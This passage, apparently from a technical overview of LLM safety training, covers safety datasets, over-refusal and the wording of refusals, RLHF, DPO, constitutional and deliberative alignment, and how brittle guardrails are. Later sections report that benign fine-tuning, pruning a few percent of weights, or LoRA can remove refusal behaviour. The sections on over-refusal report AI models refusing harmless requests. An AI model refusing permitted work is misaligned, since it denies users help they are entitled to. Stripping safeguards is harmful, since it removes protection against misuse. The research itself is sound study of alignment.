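People rarely phrase a harmful request as plainly as a test set does, which is the reason for including disguised requests and real queries.

The dataset also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. If every training prompt containing "kill" comes with a refusal, a model can get a low loss by refusing whenever the word appears. Adding an example that explains how to kill a Python process raises the loss for a model that does this. WildJailbreak, another of Olmo's sources, therefore includes both harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised versions. According to *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), some of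 its harmless prompts are designed to resemble attacks.

Training on harmless lookalikes reduces unnecessary refusals but does not eliminate them. On WildJailbreak's own test prompts, the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct refused 80.9% of disguised harmful requests, but also about 12% of the harmless lookalikes, even though it had trained on prompts from the same collection. The SFT version of Think refused only 23.4% of the harmful requests and fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. The two models' safety data came from similar sources and made up similar shares of their fine-tuning data, but the models differed in other ways, including the form of the answers they imitated. The percentage of safety data alone is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave.

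Some example refusals are a single stock sentence, while others explain the danger, suggest something safer or direct the user to help. *PsychoSafe* contains 7,019 training examples with refusals suited to different groups of risks, one of which covers suicide and self-harm. Each answer begins with reasoning that is included in the loss, so the model is also trained to identify what kind of request it has received.

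### Small doses and over-refusal

The best-known early study of how many safety examples a model needs is *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), by Federico Bianchi and colleagues. They fine-tuned models such as Meta's first LLaMA on general instructions, and found that the models became substantially safer when about 3% of the data, a few hundred examples, was safety examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* summarises the result slightly differently, saying that models trained with about 5% safety examples responded safely to around 95% of toxic prompts.

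Bianchi and colleagues also found that models trained on too many safety examples began refusing safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones, which is the main side effect of this training. Yet in Hsiung and colleagues' results, harmful answers kept falling well beyond the first thousand examples. The number of safety examples that minimises harmful compliance may therefore be too high to keep a model useful.

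Safety data in normal amounts seems to do little harm to other skills. Removing it from an earlier open recipe, *Tulu 3* (2024), left most skills roughly the same and changed only the safety average much. The paper describes safety as "orthogonal" to the rest of the mix. But *Olmo 3* reports that, in tests on an older model, adding safety data to 100,000 general examples lowered the average score across eight skills from 29.0 to 27.0, with the largest drop in coding, from 23.2 to 14.0. The safety data could have made up as much as half of that mix, though, and adding data on precise instructions lowered the coding score nearly as much. In a similar test of reasoning models, adding safety data raised the average from 39.2 to 40.9.

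### How the wording of refusals causes over-refusal

Until recently, most work on over-refusal adjusted a model after training or changed how it selected words. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, looked for the cause in the training answers. They noticed that a typical safety answer opens with a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then gives a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request.

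They took 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and had a larger model rewrite the answers in several ways, changing the rest of the wording as little as possible. They then mixed each version with the same 1,024 general examples and trained four base models on it, using a memory-saving form of LoRA. To test for over-refusal, they used the safe prompts in XSTest and a similar set called OKTest. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how often each version of the model complied:

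| Safety answers in the training data | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (safe) | OKTest (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Rationale, with statement at the end | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

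The usual form, with the statement first, produced the most over-refusal. A model trained on it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the model trained only on rationales gave the steps. Moving the statement to the end raised compliance with XSTest's safe prompts by 21 percentage points, even though the answers still contained both the statement and the rationale. The most useful rationales named the specific act, for example by saying that counterfeiting money is illegal instead of calling "this kind of behavior" illegal.

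Any fixed opening has much the same effect as a stock refusal, even if it contains no words of refusal. When Kim and Kim began every rationale with "Thank you for asking!", the model complied with only 44% of the safe XSTest prompts, close to the 39% for the refusal statement. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different wordings raised compliance to 55%. A fixed opening probably has this effect because it is very easy to learn. The model only has to detect that a prompt looks like the safety examples, and alarming words are the simplest sign of that. Once the model has written the opening, the rest of the answer tends to follow. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that supplying an apology as the opening made the Olmo base model refuse nearly everything.

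Kim and Kim tested the link to particular words directly. They trained one model for each of five words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot"), putting refusal statements only in answers to prompts containing that word. They then asked each model 50 harmless questions per word. Compliance fell for the chosen word in all five models, from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 60% to 36% for "money". Some of the damage also spread beyond the chosen word. Compliance with questions about money fell to 42% in each of the four models whose refusal statements accompanied a different word.

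Leaving out the statement raised Llama's compliance with MaliciousInstruct requests from 2% to 6%, and Mistral 7B's from 0% to 6%. These increases are small compared with the gains on safe prompts, but a developer who cares most about rare, severe harms might not accept them. Disguised requests did not widen the gap. Across four jailbreak tests, Llama's average harmful compliance was 20% with rationales alone and 21% with both parts, and Mistral's was 15% and 16%.

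Safety examples also made up 20% of the experiment's training data, about four times the share in Olmo's Instruct mix, which may have made over-refusal unusually severe. Kim and Kim report the same trend with larger safety datasets and with other model sizes. A developer who already varies the wording of refusals and includes many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would probably gain less from dropping the statement.

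The same differences appeared without any training. Kim and Kim gave the Llama base model a prompt containing three ordinary worked examples and two safety examples, followed by the request. When the safety answers contained both parts, the model complied with 4% of AdvBench requests and 52% of XSTest's safe prompts. With rationales alone, the figures were 6% and 81%. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the base model must already have been able to refuse nearly all of these harmful requests.

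## Learning from preferences and written rules

A written example shows the model which answer to give, but not which answers to avoid. SFT on a refusal makes that refusal more likely, but the loss does not single out the harmful answer. Other answers lose probability only because the total must stay at 1. Preference training adds the missing information by giving the model two answers to the same request and a judgement of which is better. People also often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

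### Collecting pairs

Developers usually start from the SFT model. For each prompt x, the model writes two answers, and a labeller chooses between them. The winner is usually written y_w and the loser y_l. If the prompt asks for help with a fraud, y_w might be a refusal and y_l a set of instructions.

It matters who writes the refusals used in preference training. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model whose developers first paired human-written refusals with the SFT model's own answers. The SFT model assigned very low probability to the human wording, and training towards that wording made the model refuse too often and lose other skills. The developers got better results when they used a system prompt to make the SFT model write the refusals itself.

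### Turning comparisons into a reward

The next step is to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that produces the score. Its training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability that one side wins:

P(y_w beats y_l) = exp(r_w) / (exp(r_w) + exp(r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

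Here r_w and r_l are the two rewards, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the refusal gets a reward of 1.2 and the fraud instructions get −0.8. The difference is 2.0, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the refusal is 0.88. The loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 2.13.

The probability that one answer is preferred depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 99.2 would also give 0.88. The reward model therefore learns to rank answers to the same prompt, without a fixed threshold above which an answer counts as safe. Even if both answers in a pair are harmful, training raises the reward of the preferred one relative to the other.

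### Reinforcement learning and its penalty

The language model now writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and the whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of the two have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving. For a single answer, the model in effect receives

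r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

If training has made the refusal 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, which reduces the refusal's reward from 1.2 to 0.9.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the language model could end up repeating a few high-scoring answers. A stock apology that scores well on alarming prompts could easily become one of them.

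The objective also has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal result is the starting model with its answers reweighted, so an answer that the starting model would never give still has a probability of zero. The reweighting grows as β shrinks. At β = 1, a reward gap of 2.0 multiplies the odds of the refusal over the fraud instructions by 7.4, and at β = 0.1 it multiplies them by about 485 million, though actual training stops well short of this ideal.

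Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing because the model has to keep writing answers during training. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, this stage of InstructGPT's training took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for SFT.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the language model itself:

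r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is nearly impossible to calculate, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt. It cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other, which leaves the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Before training, π and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Suppose training raises the refusal's log-ratio to +3 and lowers the fraud instructions' log-ratio to −5. The refusal is now about 20 times as likely as before, and the instructions are about 150 times less likely. With β at 0.1, the scaled difference between the log-ratios is 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.371. The pair also has less influence on further training, because its weight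 in the update has fallen from 0.50 to 0.31. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model can start to produce degenerate text.

DPO did at least as well as PPO in the paper's tests. When GPT-4 judged summaries of forum posts, DPO had a win rate of about 61%, compared with 57% for PPO.

But the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Values of −2 and −10 also give 0.371, even though the refusal is then only about a seventh as likely as at the start. The lost probability goes to other answers, which might be no better. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) constructs a case with three possible answers in which DPO minimises its loss while putting 90% of the probability on an answer that the starting model never gives. PPO would not do this, because its penalty keeps that answer's probability at zero.

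Training can also reach a low loss without changing the model's behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop earlier versions of a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to rank nearly every pair correctly, but the answers it wrote did not change. The paper attributes this to a small dataset and a strong initial tendency to comply. This is plausible, since a refusal that starts with a probability of one in a million only reaches one in 50,000 after becoming 20 times as likely.

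### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Early work found that training on one set of preferences could undermine another. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected two kinds of comparisons. Crowdworkers picked the more helpful answer in ordinary conversations, but when they were trying to provoke harmful answers, they picked the more harmful one so that training could steer away from it. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did poorly on the other, and too much weight on harmlessness produced evasive assistants.

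For Llama 2 (2023), Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if the prompt came from a set designed to provoke unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

The conflict remains in newer training data. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B on instructions that included safety examples, then ran DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general helpfulness dataset. In the version whose last pre-training data were ordinary web text, refusal of harmful requests fell by an average of 32.2 percentage points. The drop was 11.7 points on AdvBench and 51.9 on XSTest's unsafe prompts. They counted refusals by matching stock phrases, but a moderation model gave the same result for at least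 97% of answers. Preference training that concerns only helpfulness can therefore erode the guardrail that SFT has just built.

### Written rules as the source of the signal

Human judgements are slow to collect, and a label doesn't record why one answer is better. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, replaces human harmlessness labels with a written list of principles. In the supervised stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the revised answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model chooses the better of two answers according to the principles, and developers train the reward model on these choices.

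OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024), which the company used for its o1 and o3 models, trains the model to reason about the rules before it answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI makes the training examples:

1. Software adds the relevant safety policy to a prompt and tells a reasoning model to consult it.
2. The model writes out its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then an answer.
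3. A judge model with access to the policy discards examples with unsafe answers.
4. SFT trains the model on the original prompt, without the policy, followed by the reasoning and the answer.

The model thus has to learn the policy's content, because it won't see the text in use. Reinforcement learning follows.

Yuan and colleagues found that o3, trained to either comply or refuse, still depended too much on how a request sounded. It gave full technical details when a question about igniting a pyrotechnic material read like an engineering exercise. When a blunter version asked for the same information, it refused. OpenAI therefore changed the reward for GPT-5, announced in August 2025, to judge the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The new reward for a safety-related prompt is

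reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. Offering a safe alternative counts as a form of helpfulness. With invented scores, three answers to a dangerous request might earn:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

OpenAI calls this approach safe completions. To isolate its effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the versions on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They also found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%.

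An automatic grader found the largest gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts, at more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of this gain comes from the scoring rules, which give a bare refusal the lowest mark and safety advice a higher one, so the human reviewers' preference is better evidence. On malicious prompts about illicit activity, the grader rated the safe-completion version slightly less safe.

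The mistakes were also less serious. Of the unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% of those from GPT-5's thinking model were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of those from o3, though the two models differ in much more than safety training.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals to answers that explain the problem and suggest something safer. A test that checks only for stock refusal phrases could count many of these answers as compliance.

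### Developers' accounts of training in 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on January 21, 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call it a detailed description of the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. They list several Claude models among the authors. In *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Azar (2026) reports a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

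Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains that Claude also uses the constitution to make training data. Claude writes relevant conversations, suitable answers, and material that teaches the constitution itself, and it ranks possible answers. Developers can thus use one text to produce both the written examples for SFT and the comparisons for preference training.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded broader traits, including honesty, caution and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations, each with criteria for a good answer. On 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment and benefit, the resulting model beat one trained with the same amount of computing. When they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness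 instead, they found no significant gains on a representative set of ten tests, so the improvement came from what the reward favoured and not from the topics alone.

The trained model's refusal rate also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, many of which probe unsafe behaviour, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But refusals don't account for most of the improvement. On questions that both models answered, the trained model still scored higher in 19 of 20 tests.

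### Effects on refusal and over-refusal

Preference training often reduces compliance with harmful requests more than SFT on refusals does, and it can make refusals more selective. But the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model and the data.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models in three ways. One was ordinary SFT, and another was SFT on answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, much like the first stage of deliberative alignment. The third was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which also learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives harmful compliance on disguised requests from WildJailbreak, followed by over-refusal on XSTest:

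| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

ORPO produced the least harmful compliance in every model, and less over-refusal than plain SFT, but all three models still refused about a third of harmless prompts. In Gemma and Qwen, reasoning brought over-refusal well below ORPO's rate.

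Some of ORPO's advantage may come from its training data. Because ORPO needs preference pairs, Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, while each kind of SFT used 20,000. The advantage may also carry over poorly to unfamiliar requests. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025), ORPO's safety score fell from 0.94 on familiar data to 0.73 on one new dataset, while DPO's fell from 0.98 to 0.91.

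Results for DPO itself are less consistent. Yu and colleagues trained three models with LoRA, using refusals from one collection for SFT and preference pairs from another for DPO. In Llama 3 8B, both methods cut harmful compliance on HarmBench from 50.3% to 17.0%, but SFT raised over-refusal to 18.8% and DPO only to 2.8%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, both nearly eliminated harmful compliance, and DPO caused more over-refusal (34.8%) than SFT (28.4%). In an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, DPO left harmful compliance at 16.4% and SFT left it at 0.6%.

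These experiments mostly treat the methods as alternatives, but developers usually apply one after the other. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) applies SFT and then DPO for Hausa. After SFT on one set of examples, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test. SFT had made its refusals more fluent, while DPO mainly improved its choice of when to refuse.

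Such gains may come from the information in the rejected answers. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) suggests this explanation for its finding that DPO followed harmlessness preferences more faithfully than SFT. But later training can add little when the SFT stage is strong. Latif and colleagues found that training after SFT did not further reduce Olmo 3 7B Instruct's rate of unsafe answers.

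*Beyond SFT* (2025) gives a separate argument for using reinforcement learning on models that reason at length. It reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for safety helped with one dataset but had little or even a negative effect with others, and that the gains often came with a loss of reasoning ability.

### Whether preference training leaves a sturdier guardrail

A model can reliably refuse harmful requests after preference training and still lose that behaviour quickly in later training. There is little direct evidence on whether DPO or reinforcement learning protects against this better than SFT.

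Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct extra safety training, which reduced its harmful compliance on HEx-PHI to 0%. They then fully fine-tuned it on just 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

| Extra safety training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% |
| SFT, 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% |
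| SFT, about 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% |

Meta had already put the starting model through preference training, but harmful compliance still reached 75.4% in the version with no extra safety training. All three versions started from this model, so the experiment can't show whether SFT alone would have held up better or worse. Guo and colleagues did not test PPO, and they caution that other training methods may differ in resilience.

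The amount of safety data also seems to matter. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the larger SFT set again led to slightly lower harmful compliance after later fine-tuning, at 67.5% compared with 72.4% for the smaller set. *LoX* (2025) found the same pattern within DPO. Llama 2 7B lost less of its safety in later training on mathematics problems when it had been aligned with more preference data. If a comparison of SFT and DPO uses more data for one of them, a difference in results could therefore come from the amount of data rather than the method.

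The most encouraging evidence for reinforcement learning comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues, who fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. They had already trained one with reinforcement learning on beneficial traits, and the other was the same model before that training. Both became worse at medical questions. However, on a general test of misalignment, the score of the model with reinforcement learning fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the other. On a set of alignment questions, the drops were 0.07 and 0.46.

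Jagadeesh and colleagues call this result preliminary. The tests measured alignment more broadly than refusal, and the fine-tuning data were harmful, not benign. Since the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at this stage, the benefit could also come from large amounts of reinforcement learning in general. Lu and colleagues' results with a small model are a reason to doubt that explanation. Training it by reinforcement learning to find greatest common divisors, with rewards only for correct arithmetic, cut its refusal of harmful requests by 16.9 points.

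## The picture of guardrails as a thin layer over pre-trained knowledge

People who describe guardrails as a thin layer usually have several claims about safety training in mind:

- It needs little data.
- It changes few weights, or adds little information to the model.
- It leaves the knowledge underneath intact.
- Engineers could separate its effects from everything else the model has learned.

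They conclude that guardrails are superficial, so a little further training can strip them away and leave something like the base model.

The claims do not depend on one another. A model could learn to refuse from a few hundred examples and still change in most of its weights. The conclusion also requires the often unstated premise that later training can easily undo a small or separable change by accident.

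### How little data it takes

The claim about data comes mainly from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight LLaMA base model on only 1,000 examples, without any preference training. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote many of the others. On 300 test prompts, human raters judged the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The raters also tended to prefer its answers to those of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

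Zhou and colleagues used this result to support their superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They use "alignment" to mean all training after pre-training, which other authors call post-training.

The results on safety were weaker. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and each was paired with a partial or full refusal. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to respond unsafely when that intent was implicit. Some of its safe answers may not have come from those 13 examples, since Kissane and colleagues found that a smaller LLaMA base model already refused about half of harmful instructions.

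Hsiung and colleagues' base models kept improving well beyond their first thousand safety examples, so a handful of examples is not enough for reliable refusal. The full set of about 7,700 is still tiny compared with a pre-training corpus, and the claim about data holds in that sense.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that LIMA looked mainly at chat, where style counts for a lot. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Scores rose roughly as a power law,

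score ∝ D^(1/b)

where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each case. If b were 4, for instance, 16 times as many examples would double the score. In mathematics and multi-step questions, mistakes of format mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while mistakes of reasoning kept falling.

They also trained one version of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time. A judge that rewards chat style can therefore make a model seem fully trained when it still gets most answers wrong.

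Raghavendra and colleagues did not test refusal, which probably involves both style and skill. A model can learn the format of a stock apology very quickly. Recognising a disguised request for help with fraud is closer to a reasoning problem, so more examples should keep improving performance.

### How much information it adds

Counting examples is a crude measure, because a long example may tell the model almost nothing new. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, count bits instead. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

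C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it has access to θ

The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it.

To adapt the model, some of their programs contain training examples and fine-tune it on them before it answers, some contain a small set of added weights such as a LoRA, and others contain only a prompt. Common software libraries do not count towards a program's length. The model itself compresses the examples and prompts, so a token it gives a probability of 1/2 takes about one bit, and a token it gives a probability of 1/1,024 takes about ten. Examples that resemble what the model already predicts therefore add little to the program's length.

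Vergara-Browne and colleagues applied this to three base models and three tasks: school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and instruction following. On the mathematics test, the unadapted models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. The best instruction-following scores required programs of somewhat more than a megabyte.

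These figures also help to settle the dispute with Raghavendra and colleagues. Half a kilobyte is enough to get most of the available score in mathematics, but the last few points may need far more information. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) instead examines what proportion of alignment is superficial. It defines the superficial part as whatever a model gains when developers retrain only its output layer, and finds that reasoning needs more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that retraining this layer yields neither short programs nor high scores, so it is a poor test of how little information a task needs.

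They also compared models before and after post-training. The Olmo 3 7B base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. On this account, post-training mostly lets short programs reach abilities that previously required long ones. However, the post-training data included training examples for this mathematics test, which could explain part of the effect.

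None of the tasks was refusal. Even without calculating the shortest program, we can see that a fairly short one exists for refusing plain harmful requests, because Kim and Kim's prompt of five worked examples, at most a few pages of text, made a Llama base model refuse fairly selectively. Disguised requests may need a much longer program.

A behaviour that takes only a short program to add is not necessarily easy for unrelated training to remove. A password is only a few bytes long, but random typing almost never finds it. The change needed to weaken refusal also has a short description. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, the refusal direction takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per entry. But fine-tuning on mathematics problems does not search for that direction, so if it weakens refusal anyway, something other than the small number of bits must explain why.

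### Whether the knowledge underneath survives

Most evidence supports the claim that safety training leaves knowledge in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that the locations where models store simple facts stay stable through post-training. The claim is also supported by research with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break hidden states into separate features, each tied to a concept. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model usually works well on the chat model too, and one study found that fewer than 1% of features were new.

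Knowledge can stay in place while the model's ability to use it changes. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that took place after Llama 3 8B's pre-training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. A version fine-tuned on multi-step questions that contained no newer information answered 32% correctly. Their experiments also suggest that such training helps a model absorb new facts later, so not all of a model's knowledge has to come from pre-training.

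The evidence for dangerous knowledge is less direct, because tests of general knowledge say little about it. Task complexity suggests a way to measure it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information a model holds about a task as

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

that is, the number of bits the weights save. They propose using it to judge how much the release of a model's weights would help with an unsafe task. The same quantity could show whether safety training removes hazardous knowledge or only makes the model less willing to use it. If the saving were as large for the aligned model as for the base model, the knowledge would still be there.

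### Whether safety occupies its own part of the weights

The best-known evidence that refusal occupies a small part of a model comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They scored every weight in two chat versions of Llama 2 for its importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary answers. They then looked for weights that mattered a lot to refusals but little to ordinary answers.

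Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero made Llama 2 7B Chat almost entirely stop refusing. Its average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. A parallel analysis found that removing about 2.5% of the directions within the weight matrices, instead of single weights, had a similar effect.

The 3% excludes every weight that is important to ordinary answers, so it is not the whole guardrail. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without making this exclusion, refusal disappeared but accuracy also fell to about 35%. Many of the weights that refusal depends on most are therefore also needed to write sensibly, which is to be expected because a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as fraud.

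If accidental damage to the sparse safety weights caused erosion, protecting them should prevent it. Wei and colleagues froze the highest-scoring safety weights and fine-tuned the model on small numbers of ordinary Alpaca instructions. The table shows harmful compliance afterwards on 100 AdvBench requests, counting any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
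|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples nearly eliminated refusal, even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning builds new pathways around the original mechanism, much as LoRA can weaken refusal without changing the original weights. The result is strong evidence against the idea that refusal erodes *because* it is stored in a few exposed weights.

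Wei and colleagues tested only Llama 2 chat models, but others have found sparse safety mechanisms in other models. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared models after SFT with the same models after DPO. Copying the activity of about 20,000 neurons from the DPO model into the SFT model recovered more than 90% of DPO's safety gains. That was 5.7% of the neurons in a Llama 2 model, 4.4% in a Mistral model and 2.9% in a Gemma model. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons did much worse.

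Such results show that a small set can be enough to change behaviour, but not that safety is located only there. Another set might work as well, as Yu and colleagues' differing neuron sets suggest. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) proposes a stricter test. It applies four methods of finding safety regions to different sets of harmful prompts and measures how much the resulting regions overlap. A real safety region should be much the same whichever prompts the researchers use.

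Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea of a separate region more broadly. They worked with five Llama and Qwen models and began with the total change that alignment makes to each weight matrix:

Δ = W_aligned − W_base

A standard decomposition splits Δ into directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for. Several proposed defences assume that the leading directions encode safety. To test this, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 unsafe answers. They then kept only the part of each resulting change that lay along either the leading alignment directions or random ones. If the leading directions encoded only safety, they should be no more useful for mathematics than random ones.

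For Llama 2 7B, with half of the available directions kept, the results were:

| Part of the new change kept | Mathematics accuracy after mathematics training | Harmfulness (1 to 5) after unsafe training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.74 |
| Half, random directions | 25% | 2.09 to 2.15 |
| Half, leading alignment directions | 26% | 2.61 |
| All | 30% | 3.41 |

The leading directions increased both harmfulness and mathematical ability more than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that they are simply directions in which any change has a large effect on behaviour. However, the difference was somewhat greater for harmfulness. The leading directions retained 52% of the rise in harmfulness, about twice as much as random ones, and 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50% for random ones. The two smaller Qwen models show a similar imbalance, while the two effects are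 closer in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The leading directions may therefore have some extra connection with safety, though they are far from exclusive to it.

Further experiments also showed no clean separation. When one-fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, removing the part of the resulting change along the alignment directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy. Harmful training and reversed alignment both make a model less safe, yet the changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with the reverse of alignment.

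Ponkshe and colleagues report a similar overlap between hidden states for harmful and useful prompts. This result and the success of linear probes in separating the two kinds of prompt can both be right, just as two crowds can spread out across the same room and still stand mostly on opposite sides of it. The overlap measure tests whether the two sets of hidden states spread across the same space, while a linear probe tests whether a flat boundary can divide them.

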